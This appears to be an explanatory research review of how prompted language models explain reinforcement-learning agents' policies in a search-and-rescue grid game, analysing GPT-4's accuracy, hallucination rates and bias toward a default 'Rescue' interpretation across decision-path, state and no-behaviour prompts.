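# Whether Prompted Language Model Explanations Generalise to Unseen Policies

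## What it means to explain a policy the examples did not show

A large language model can describe in ordinary words why another system, such as a robot, a game player or a trained neural network, acted as it did. Researchers call that system an agent. The language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and of what the agent has just done, then writes a few sentences of explanation. The technique belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to explain the decisions of agents trained by trial and error to earn a reward. Written explanations are useful because people can't read the reasons for a decision directly from the numbers inside a neural network.

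Researchers usually show the language model, here called the explainer, a few example explanations to imitate. The explainer may then do well on agents that behave like the ones in those examples. It is much less clear whether its explanations stay correct for an agent that follows a different rule, partly because "different" and "correct" can each mean several things.

### An engineer moves east

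Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, ran many of their tests in a simple search-and-rescue game. An engineer and a medic move through a grid of twenty rooms. The engineer can clear rubble, and the medic can rescue victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. Each room has coordinates (x, y), with x increasing to the east and y to the south. Neither agent knows what a room contains until one of them has been there. In each time step, an agent can either move to a neighbouring room or do its job.

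The state is the game's record of where the two agents are at one moment, where they have found rubble and victims, and which rooms they have explored. An action is one thing an agent does in one step. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the policy involves no randomness, it is a function from states to actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. States and actions, together with a rule for how actions change the state and a reward for good outcomes, make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is unknown and work only from states and actions.

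The engineer is in room (1, 0), in the northernmost row, and moves east. Two policies would produce this move. Under the Search policy, the engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble. Under the Rescue policy, it clears rubble as soon as it finds some. This state is ambiguous because the two policies agree on the current action but disagree on the next one. The game also has a third policy, Fixed, under which the agents follow a set route and ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, has the same engineer make the same move but calls the Search and Rescue policies Explore and Exploit.

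So the move east does not show why the engineer made it. The explainer has to work out the reason from something else in the prompt, or guess.

### The four parts of the prompt

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each a sample input with a finished explanation, without changing the model's weights. It relies on in-context learning, which *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes as inferring answers from input-output pairs without gradient updates. All the explainer's information about the particular agent is therefore in the prompt, and anything else it uses is general knowledge from its original training.

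The prompt has had the same four parts since the first version of the method, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) set out in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*:

1. A description of the environment. For the rescue game this gives the rules, and it also corrects some habits of the language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had north and south the other way round by default, and tended to treat rubble as an obstacle to movement, which in this game it is not.
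2. Instructions for reading the behaviour data.
3. The worked examples.
4. The case to explain, meaning the behaviour data for the current state and the action the agent took.

People write the first three parts once. A program fills in the fourth for every new case.

Zhang and colleagues train a decision tree to copy the agent's actions and use it as a readable surrogate for the policy. For any given state, the decision path is the list of conditions met between the tree's root and the action at the end of a branch, such as that room (3, 4) contains rubble or that the engineer is not in room (1, 1). This path can break the tie over the engineer in room (1, 0), because the Search path consists mostly of checks on whether rooms have been explored and the Rescue path of checks for rubble. Prompts that include a decision path are called Path prompts. For comparison, the researchers also used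 State prompts, which contain sampled pairs of states and actions, and No BR ("no behaviour representation") prompts, which contain no behaviour data.

Several of these parts can contain information about a policy. The search-and-rescue prompts of 2025 contained one worked example for each of the three policies. The instructions in the Path prompt also warned that the agent might not be making optimal decisions. The decision path carries information about the policy whatever the examples contain. So if an explainer gets a strange policy right, the reason may be the worked examples, the warning or the path.

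### Three ways for a policy to be "unseen"

In the strict sense, an unseen policy is one of a type that none of the worked examples comes from, so anyone can identify it by reading the prompt. Removing the Search example makes Search unseen, even though the engineer behaves exactly as before. The explainer's original training data may still have included many search parties. Zhang and colleagues rely on something like this. They assume that the task lies within what the language model was trained on, and do not expect the method to work where it needs specialised knowledge that the model lacks, such as neurosurgery.

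An unexpected policy is one that goes against what the explainer assumes a sensible agent would do. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes the assumption people usually make, that other agents hold beliefs consistent with what they observe and act efficiently towards their goals. The mathematical version, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones. Lu and colleagues tested four language models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4o, on the behaviour of trained agents in seven control tasks, and concluded that the models' existing assumptions about optimal behaviour limited their understanding of what the agents were doing. In the rescue game, GPT-4 tended to treat the engineer as a Rescue engineer when the evidence was ambiguous, which is a reasonable guess about somebody working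 in a disaster zone but is wrong whenever the engineer is following the Search policy.

The policy may also be familiar while the states are not. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues argue that even the most informative trajectories from an agent's training may give little insight into what it does under different conditions. They therefore steer the agent into more varied states and show people what it does there. In their user study, this method beat the baselines on one of two tasks in which people judged whether an agent would perform well.

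The engineer is an example of how this happens without any change of policy. Once a Search engineer has explored the last room, it starts on the rubble, and from then on its moves look like Rescue. A worked example taken from the middle of the exploration does not show this switch. Similarly, a Rescue engineer that knows of no rubble has to look for some, and while it is looking, its moves look like Search.

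It matters whether a test varies if a policy is unseen or if it is unexpected. Fixed is surely the oddest of the three policies, but the 2025 prompts contain an example of it, so it is unexpected without being unseen. If the Rescue example is removed, Rescue becomes unseen but is still what GPT-4 would guess by default. An explainer could then score well on Rescue without having learned anything from the other examples, because its default happened to be right. A poor score on Search from a prompt that includes a Search example shows that an example can fail to overcome a default, but it is not evidence about unseen policies. A more informative test would use a policy that is both absent from the examples and contrary to the default, test it in ordinary states, and compare the results with those for the same policy when the prompt includes an example of it.

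### Correct, plausible and useful

Suppose the engineer is following Search, and the explainer writes that the engineer moved east to get closer to some rubble. This explanation is false, though anyone looking at the map would probably accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In one of their examples, which is close to the present case, a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decision. That text will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and describe a hypothetical judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing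 but false account of how the model reached it.

An explanation is useful if it helps somebody do something, such as predict the agent's next move or decide whether to rely on it. A useful explanation need not be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but every highlight would misdescribe how the model worked.

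Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a less strict standard: an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful for its purpose and audience, much as people get by with rough ideas of what a pet or another person is thinking. This seems right for a medic who only wants to know roughly where the engineer is heading, but it is less reassuring for new policies. If an explainer always assumes Rescue, it will be useful as long as the engineers follow Rescue, but its users will have no warning that its explanations may be wrong for an engineer who follows Search.

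Jacovi and Goldberg do not demand perfect faithfulness either, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They expect that no method will achieve it, and want researchers to establish for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. How an explainer fares on unseen policies is one such question, and it has no agreed test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

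### What watching an agent cannot settle

The explanations are post hoc, meaning that the explainer produces them after the decision and without access to the agent's workings. This is what the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box, while mechanistic interpretability examines the internal computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no post hoc method can guarantee that its explanations match the agent's actual decision process.

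Waiting resolves some of the uncertainty. For example, one more step is enough to tell Search from Rescue in an ambiguous state. But some uncertainty provably remains however long one waits.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a policy π as the joint product of a reward function R, which stands for what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π completely, for every state, any R is compatible with it, because the planner could ignore R and always output π. Less trivial constructions also work. Suppose R gives 1 for whatever action π takes in a state and 0 for every other action. A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then reproduces π exactly. So does an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with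 the lowest, if we flip the sign of R. In the same way, the engineer's moves fit both an agent that wants to make them and an agent that wants the opposite and always errs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails to identify an agent's goal, because the degenerate pairs are among the simplest available and any sensible pair has a counterpart of similar complexity with the reward reversed. This part of the argument is semi-formal, since complexity depends on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language. Inferring a goal therefore requires assumptions about the agent that no observation supplies. The explainer's expectation of sensible behaviour is one such assumption. It causes the errors on unexpected policies, but an explainer with no assumption of this kind could not attribute a goal to any agent.

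A similar limit applies to explaining how an agent's network computes its moves. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a given delay. The network with feedback has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as one whole, and the other has zero. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. These networks are not agents in a rescue game, but a text written from an agent's moves alone likewise cannot establish how its network arrived at them.

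### What a grader can check

An explanation can still be right or wrong about the policy as a pattern of behaviour. Claims that the engineer is searching, is heading for room (0, 4) and will go south next can all be checked against later states. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the policies in their rescue game by hand, as explicit rules, so they knew each agent's strategy and target in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. That objection does not apply here because the graders understood the policies, but it would apply to a trained network, which they would not understand.

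Zhang and colleagues use five measures to grade an explanation and a follow-up prediction of the agent's next step. The examples are all about a Rescue engineer.

| Measure | What has to be right | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | The overall pattern of behaviour | "Prioritises removing rubble" is right, "prioritises searching" is wrong |
| Category | The kind of target: rubble, a victim or an unexplored room | "Moves south to get closer to rubble" is right, wherever the rubble is |
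| Goal | The particular target | "Rubble in (0, 4)" is wrong if the engineer goes on to clear (1, 1) instead |
| Action | The next action | "Will move south to (0, 3)" is right if it does |
| Intent | The reason for the next action | "South, because (1, 4) is unexplored" is wrong if it is going for the rubble in (0, 4) |

An explainer can pass some of these and fail others. It can predict the next action correctly for the wrong reason, for instance if it notices that an agent keeps going north and south but not that the agent is ignoring the victims.

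The measures also set how finely to describe a goal, which is partly a matter of choice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They see no general way to tell a goal described by n propositions from one described by the same n and one more, and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This is a minor problem in the rescue game, because the rules that control the engineer name a target room. A trained network has no such list of rules, and a grader who accepts "rubble" will report a higher score than one who requires the room number.

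*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether an explainer gets basic facts about an environment right, such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end. For small environments, a program can compute the exact answers, which provides a test oracle, a source of known correct answers to grade against. Gross and Spieker argue that an explainer that gets these facts wrong cannot ground a faithful explanation of any policy in that environment. Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient. The questions concern optimal behaviour, and an explainer that can identify the best action may be more likely to assume that the policy takes it.

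## Hand-graded explanations of three policies in a search-and-rescue game

Zhang, Campbell and colleagues published their search-and-rescue experiment in three stages. In September 2023, they checked 30 of GPT-4's explanations for false statements, ten for each of three policies, and described the results as exploratory. In November, they changed how they copied the policies and graded a larger set of GPT-4's explanations by hand. In April 2025, they reprinted the November accuracies with new names for the policies, and added two other games, three other language models and a new study with human participants. The hand-graded accuracies in the 2025 paper are therefore for the 2023 version of GPT-4.

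In the September paper, the "fixed" agents always went north, but by November they moved in a north-south pattern. The September paper also called the policy of exploring every room first "sub-optimal", though that policy had the more neutral name Explore by November. The earlier label suggests that the researchers, too, thought helping at once was the sensible policy.

### Copying the policy into a tree

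The first step is to build the surrogate tree. In September 2023 the researchers fitted it to recorded runs of the agent. From November they used DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011. Zhang and colleagues write its aim as:

π̂ = arg min_{π ∈ Π} E_{s*, a* ~ π*} [ L(s*, a*, π) ]

Here π* is the agent's policy and π̂ is the tree that copies it. Π is the set of candidates, in this case decision trees. The loss L(s*, a*, π) measures how badly a candidate π reproduces the agent's action a* in state s*, and E averages this loss over the states and actions in the data. The researchers leave L general. In the simplest case, it is 0 if the candidate picks the agent's action and 1 otherwise, so the formula selects the tree that disagrees with the agent least often.

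A tree that learns only from the agent's own runs has a weakness. Sooner or later it makes a move that the agent would not have made. This takes it to a state that the training data may not cover, where it is more likely to go wrong again. DAgger deals with this in rounds:

1. Run the agent and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Run the tree, and for each state it reaches, look up what the agent's policy would do there.
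4. Add these new pairs to the record, fit a new tree and repeat.

Step 3 requires the researchers to put the agent in new states and see what it does, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. Putting the agent in new states is easy in a simulated game but harder with a robot in a real building.

To measure how accurately the trees copied the policies, the researchers ran 5,000 games from random starting positions and counted how often each tree chose the same action as the agent. For Fixed it always did. For Rescue the rate was 96.42% for the engineer and 87.05% for the medic, and for Search it was 82.94% and 87.72%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the trees' lack of memory and to the ambiguous states they deliberately built into the game. The lack of memory seems to matter more. Each tree copies only one policy, so disagreements between Search and Rescue should not affect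 its accuracy. But if a Search engineer picks one of two equally close rooms and sticks to that choice, the tree cannot reliably predict the engineer's next action unless the current state records the choice.

The copies were worse in the two games added in 2025, at 77.90% for Pacman and 75.02% for BabyAI, in which an agent must find a red ball among other objects. The researchers generate an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. Even then, the tree may have reached that action by a different process. The September paper therefore says only that the agent "may have reasoned with" the rules on the path.

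### From a path to an explanation

A program extracts the decision path, Path(π̂, sₜ), for the state at time t, and a template turns each check on the path into a short sentence.

GPT-4 has to find a purpose in the resulting list of conditions, which can be long. One path that Zhang and colleagues print in full, for an engineer moving east from room (0, 2), has 32 conditions, 18 of which only rule out a room as the location of the engineer or the medic.

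In an exchange from the September 2023 paper, GPT-4 explained that the medic had moved to room (3, 3) because the adjacent room (3, 4) was unexplored, which suggested that the medic was prioritising exploration. The user then asked why the medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that if there was a victim there, either the observation had missed it or the medic had not taken it into account. GPT-4 could not tell whether there was a victim because a Path prompt contains only the conditions on the path, not the whole map. The September instructions told GPT-4 to draw conclusions from such gaps, since an important fact missing from the path may not matter to what the agent is doing.

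State and No BR prompts contain the whole map, as a row of five digits for each room. The digits show whether someone has explored the room and whether it contains a victim, rubble, the engineer or the medic. For example, [1, 0, 1, 0, 0] is an explored room with rubble in it. The researchers used digits to save space, since one map took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in words but 440 as digits. A State prompt also needs room for several more maps, each with the action the agent took there. In September there were five, which Zhang and colleagues say was all that fitted.

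A Path prompt has information about the policy that a No BR prompt lacks, but it also uses words instead of digits and leaves out most of the map. Comparing the two prompts is therefore not a clean test of whether a decision path helps.

### Three kinds of state

Rubble, victims and agents start each game in random rooms. The researchers sampled states from games played under Search and Rescue and sorted them into three groups:

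- In long-term states, the agent is heading for a room, a pile of rubble or a victim, but will not get there in the next step.
- In short-term states, it will enter the room, clear the rubble or rescue the victim in the next step.
- In ambiguous states, as with the engineer in room (1, 0), only the next action tells Search from Rescue.

The Fixed policy has no such groups because its agent follows a set route and has no target. Its explanations can therefore be right or wrong only about the strategy, not about the category or the goal.

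A human expert graded 20 GPT-4 explanations for each combination of policy, kind of state and prompt, so a difference of 0.05 corresponds to one explanation. The prompts contained a worked example for every policy, so the results cover unexpected policies but not unseen ones.

### What GPT-4 got right

Each cell in this table gives the accuracy for strategy, then category, then exact goal.

| Policy and state | Path | State | No BR |
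| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue, long-term | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Search, long-term | 0.90 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.15 |
| Search, short-term | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.90 / 0.90 |
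| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Fixed (strategy only) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The largest differences are in the ambiguous Search states and in Fixed. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 ambiguous Search cases with a Path prompt and in none with the other two prompts. For Fixed, the counts were 16 with Path, one with State and none with No BR.

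The results for exact goals are much worse. In long-term Search states, Path explanations named the right kind of target in 75% of cases but the right room in only 25%. In ambiguous Search states, the figures were 80% and 35%. GPT-4 usually identified that the engineer was heading to an unexplored room, but usually not which one.

This is probably because the researchers train the tree to reproduce moves, not destinations. If several unexplored rooms lie to the east, the tree can predict the move east without a condition that identifies the room the engineer will end up in. Goals under Rescue may be easier because the agents usually know of only a few piles of rubble, and a Rescue path is likely to mention the relevant one.

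Zhang and colleagues say that Path explanations were more accurate on every measure except in long-term Rescue states, where State was slightly ahead on strategy and category. Their table shows a larger exception in short-term Search states, where Path explanations named the exact goal in 70% of cases, compared with 95% for State and 90% for No BR. When an engineer is about to enter an unexplored room, that room is its goal, which is easy to identify from a full map. The decision path may not show that the room is unexplored.

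To explain the long-term Rescue result, the researchers suggest that Rescue paths are harder to read. A Rescue agent has to consider rubble and unexplored rooms at the same time, whereas a Search agent first checks whether it has explored every room and only then looks for rubble. This would explain why Path scored 0.70 on strategy for Rescue and 0.90 for Search, but not why ambiguous Rescue states, which should have equally complicated paths, also scored 0.90. The gap between 14 and 18 correct answers out of 20 could also be due to chance.

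### False statements in the explanations

The researchers also counted hallucinations. In September 2023 they distinguished two kinds, statements that were factually wrong and statements that rested on incorrect assumptions. The November paper gives a single rate for each group of cases:

| Policy and state | Path | No BR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue, long-term | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Rescue, short-term | 0.00 | 0.12 |
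| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Search, long-term | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Search, short-term | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Search, ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Fixed | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The unit of these rates is unclear. A count out of 20 explanations can give 0.10 or 0.15 but not 0.12, so the researchers may have averaged two judgements of each explanation. Whatever the unit, Path had the lowest rate in every row.

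State prompts had a high rate of false statements, at 0.50 in long-term Search states and 0.57 for Fixed, where No BR had only 0.30. Adding real examples of the agent's behaviour therefore made GPT-4 more likely to say false things about a Fixed agent. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4 was more cautious without behaviour data, so it made fewer claims and fewer false ones, but also explained less. The September paper had already found the same pattern for agents that always went north.

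A low hallucination rate does not mean that explanations are right. With No BR prompts, the rate was lower in ambiguous Search states (0.22) than in ambiguous Rescue states (0.32), although GPT-4 never identified the strategy correctly in the Search states and did so 70% of the time in the Rescue states. The graders evidently did not count a mistaken strategy as a hallucination. An explanation that wrongly says a Search engineer is heading for some rubble may still be right that the rubble exists. Someone who checked only the stated facts would miss mistaken strategies, which are the most common error for unexpected policies.

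### Does GPT-4 assume Rescue?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a default assumption. When GPT-4 is given a description of the task and a state that fits several policies, it assumes the agent is following Rescue, and only the decision path is enough to overcome this. They give the same explanation for Fixed. Participants in the November study often made the same assumption.

The ambiguous states fit this account well. GPT-4 missed Search 20 times in a row with both the State and No BR prompts. If it had been choosing between Search and Rescue at random, the probability of this would be about one in a million for each prompt. In the corresponding Rescue states, GPT-4 got the strategy right in 60% and 70% of cases with the same prompts.

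But an explainer that always assumed Rescue would have scored 100% on those Rescue states. GPT-4 probably didn't answer "Search" in the remaining 30 to 40%, because it never gave that answer in ambiguous states where "Search" was correct. It may have described the move without identifying a strategy, or given some other reason for it.

The long-term Rescue states are a bigger problem for the idea that GPT-4 simply assumed Rescue. With a No BR prompt, which contains nothing about the agent's behaviour to compete with that default, GPT-4 identified the strategy in only 25% of these states. This should have been one of its best results. When the target was several rooms away, GPT-4 may have chosen something closer or avoided naming a target at all. The hallucination rate of 0.38 suggests that it was not just being cautious.

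In short-term Search states, GPT-4 did not always rely on the default. Without any behaviour data, it correctly said in 90% of cases that the agent was going to an unexplored room, but it identified the overall strategy in only 40%. GPT-4 may have recognised what the agent was about to do but fitted it into a rescue mission, for instance by saying that the engineer was entering the room to look for rubble to clear. It would then have been using the map to infer the agent's immediate action and the default to infer its larger purpose.

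GPT-4 leaned towards Rescue when the agent's current move was compatible with it and nothing nearby gave a simpler reason for the move, so "GPT-4 assumes Rescue" is too strong. The bias is still serious, since people would most want an explanation when the state is ambiguous.

The evidence for Fixed is weaker. The accuracies show that GPT-4 was wrong with State and No BR prompts, but not which policy it named instead, because attributing Search to a Fixed agent would get the same mark as attributing Rescue to it. The researchers read the explanations and report that GPT-4 assumed Rescue, which is quite believable. A table of how often GPT-4 named each policy, for agents following each policy, would show how often this happened and what went wrong in the ambiguous Rescue cases.

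With Path prompts there is no sign of the bias. Averaged over the three kinds of state, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 93% of Search cases and 87% of Rescue cases. For State prompts the averages were 37% and 70%, and for No BR they were 20% and 62%. (These averages count the three kinds equally, which is not how often they come up in a game.)

The reason the Path prompts worked is less certain. Zhang and colleagues say that the decision path imposes a "prior over agent behavior" strong enough to override GPT-4's own assumptions about the agent. But the path may also have worked by leaving out information. If there is rubble in room (3, 0) and the Search path never checks that room, the prompt does not mention the rubble, so GPT-4 cannot give it as the reason for the move. GPT-4 would then get the strategy right without having to overcome any assumption.

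The researchers suggest adding the current map to Path prompts, because the path often contains too little information to predict the agent's next step. This change would also test the two explanations of why Path works. If accuracy on ambiguous Search states stayed near 90% with the rubble in view, the path would be overriding the default. If accuracy dropped sharply, much of the benefit would have come from hiding the rubble.

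The wording of the instructions is another possible cause. The State and No BR prompts printed in the 2025 paper for the search-and-rescue game ask only why a neural network chose the action, and they lack the Path prompt's warning about suboptimal decisions. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with prompts about software agents on an energy grid, noting that asking a language model to "explain why the agent chose" an action assumes that the action was correct. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, but it did not test a neutral version of the question, which could separate the effect of the wording from the model's own tendency to defer to the agent.

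The search-and-rescue experiment has the same gap. Adding the warning to the No BR prompt would show how much of the bias goes away when GPT-4 is merely told that the agent might be behaving oddly. The warning would probably help with Fixed, where the behaviour is odd, but it might help less with Search, since exploring first is a reasonable plan and a warning about bad decisions does not suggest it. The worked examples may also have pushed GPT-4 towards Rescue.

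The most surprising result is that in ambiguous states GPT-4 did no better with the State prompts, which contained real moves by a Search agent, than with no behaviour data. GPT-4 did use the samples for Fixed agents, whose next move it could often predict from the north-south pattern. Working out a search strategy from a handful of maps written as digits is harder. It requires noticing which rooms the engineer passed through without clearing the rubble, and a random sample may contain few such moments. The result shows that a few examples in an awkward format did not correct GPT-4 in 2023, but it is weak evidence about whether examples of behaviour can correct a wrong assumption in general.

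### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the hand-graded experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The 2025 paper added GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the small open model Starling, all from 2023 or earlier. It used GPT-4o to rank their explanations instead of grading them by hand, and path explanations usually came first. A ranking shows which of three explanations is best but not whether any of them is right, so we can't tell from it whether Llama 2 also mistook Search agents for Rescue agents.

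The method is still in use. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied the policies of game-playing neural networks into decision trees and two kinds of regression model, and used a multimodal model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to put the results into words for visualisation. They measured how closely the copies match the original policy, how well the copies play and how well people understand the copies.

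*ReShap* also avoids one limit of the earlier work. A decision tree needs structured inputs, such as whether a room contains rubble, and cannot work directly from images. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress the game's images into 16 numbers, and build the tree on those. However, these learned numbers have no ready-made meaning. A language model can reason about a condition such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble", but it has very little to work with when the condition is a threshold on the seventh of 16 numbers, and may have to rely on assumptions about what a good player would do.

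Another way to avoid errors in the copy is to give the explainer the agent's real rules. Some robots run on a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure that sets out which action to take under which conditions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) discusses systems that put such a tree and its current state into a language model's prompt, and points out that the explanation is still not guaranteed to match the tree's reasoning. An accurate description of the policy removes one source of error, but the explainer can still misread it. The accuracies in the search-and-rescue game don't separate these two kinds of error, because the graders did not record whether a wrong Path explanation came from a misleading path or from GPT-4 misreading a good one.

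The closest evidence on how much a better model would help comes from Gross and Spieker, who tested three open-weight models on facts about seven small environments. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Stronger models should therefore make fewer mistakes about the map, and they can probably do more with a row of digits than GPT-4 could in 2023. They also accept much longer prompts, so a State prompt could now include entire games instead of a few isolated moves, and the Search agent's habit of walking past rubble would have a fair chance of appearing in them. With a No BR prompt, however, even a model that read the map perfectly could not tell Search from Rescue in an ambiguous state. It could at best say that both are possible, and none of the grades in this experiment gave credit for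 that answer.

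## What the worked examples give away

GPT-4's prompt for each test case in the search-and-rescue game included three finished explanations, one for each policy that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its success at recognising Search with a Path prompt therefore does not show how it would have done without a Search example.

The researchers printed their instructions and the Search example in full, but not the Rescue and Fixed examples. The printed text still shows that the Path, State and No BR prompts differed in more than the behaviour data, and that some of these differences could have affected the scores.

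### An expert who did not know the policy

A human expert wrote the example explanations. Zhang and colleagues gave the expert the same description that the language model received and did not reveal which policy the agent was following. Withholding the policy prevents one kind of leak. An expert who knew that the engineer was following Search could have written "the engineer is exploring" even where nothing in the input supported it, and GPT-4 might have learned from such examples to name strategies without evidence.

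An expert who doesn't know the policy can still write a wrong explanation. The researchers knew each agent's real target, but they do not report checking the example explanations against it. Where the evidence is ambiguous, an expert who expects engineers to clear rubble will probably write that expectation into the example. Participants in the November 2023 study often made this assumption, so the expert may well have made it too. Hiding the policy from the expert also doesn't affect which states become examples, and the researchers do not explain how they picked the three.

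### A Search engineer that goes for rubble

The Search example in the Path prompt is the engineer's move east from room (0, 2), which has the 32-condition decision path. The expert explains that room (2, 2) contains rubble and that the engineer seems to be "primarily looking for rooms containing rubble" to remove it. One would expect this kind of explanation for Rescue.

The expert's explanation may still be correct, because this move could come from the stage after exploration, when a Search engineer clears rubble. Apart from the conditions on where the engineer and the medic are, the path has 11 conditions about rubble, two about victims and one about whether a room has been explored, so the expert had little reason to write anything else. That is odd for a Search path, which should be mostly exploration checks. The tree may have used one room as a sign that exploration was over, or the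 example may have the wrong label. Either way, this example did not show GPT-4 how a Search engineer behaves while it is still exploring.

If GPT-4 had copied the example's conclusion, it would have said "rubble" too often, which would lower the Path scores for Search and raise them for Rescue. The accuracies show no sign of this, since GPT-4 did slightly better on Search than on Rescue with Path prompts. But GPT-4 could also have copied the expert's method of finding what most of the conditions are about and giving that as the agent's purpose. This method gives "rubble" in the example and "exploration" when the path is full of exploration checks, so it could raise Path scores for every policy. It wouldn't help with the other two prompts, which contain no conditions.

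This possibility is encouraging for unseen policies, because a model that has learned to read a decision path does not need an example of each policy, provided the path mentions what the agent is pursuing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues found something similar in an older experiment, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla a text game in which it had to discover which of colour, shape and texture mattered. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could handle the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. However, Chinchilla was playing the game itself, not explaining another player, and the researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two properties shown.

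### The example in the other two prompts

The State and No BR prompts share a different worked example, with the whole map written as digits. The engineer is in room (2, 2) and moves north to (2, 1). The expert explains that room (1, 1) contains rubble and that the engineer is probably moving towards the closest rubble. But the move also brings the engineer closer to all three unexplored rooms on the map, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

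Zhang and colleagues say this example is also for Search. If they are right, the expert's explanation is wrong, because a Search engineer does not go for rubble while any room is unexplored. GPT-4's failure to identify Search in ambiguous states with these two prompts may then come partly from an example in which an expert makes the same mistake, not only from its own assumptions.

The example is unlikely to be the whole cause. It shows an engineer heading for rubble two rooms away, which makes it a good model for long-term Rescue states. If GPT-4 had simply been copying it, the No BR prompt should have done well in those states, yet GPT-4 identified the strategy in only five of 20 cases. Half of those cases concerned the medic, though, who goes for victims, so the example fits them less closely. The study participants also assumed Rescue without having read the prompt. My best guess is that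 GPT-4 leaned towards Rescue anyway and that the example made this worse.

The shared example creates another problem for the State prompt. Its worked explanation shows how to explain a move from the map alone, without referring to any sampled moves. This may be one reason real moves by a Search agent did not help GPT-4 in ambiguous Search states.

### A warning in one prompt out of three

In this game, only the Path instructions contain the warning about suboptimal decisions, which applies "if there seems like no reasonable goal" behind the action. The warning could therefore explain part of Path's advantage on Fixed agents, but probably not on Search agents, because GPT-4 can usually find a reasonable goal for a Search engineer, even if it is the wrong one.

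The prompts for the two games added in 2025 are more consistent:

| Game | Printed worked explanation | Warning about suboptimal decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | Different for Path | Path only |
| Pacman | Same for all three prompts | All three prompts |
| BabyAI | Same for all three prompts | None |

With these more closely matched prompts, Path's advantage was less consistent. When GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanations of Pacman's moves for correctness, it put No BR first in 40% of cases and Path first in 32%. Path still led on informativeness, and it led on both criteria in BabyAI. This is only weak evidence that the prompt differences mattered in the rescue game, since a Pacman state consists of just 13 simple facts, which GPT-4 can read without a decision path.

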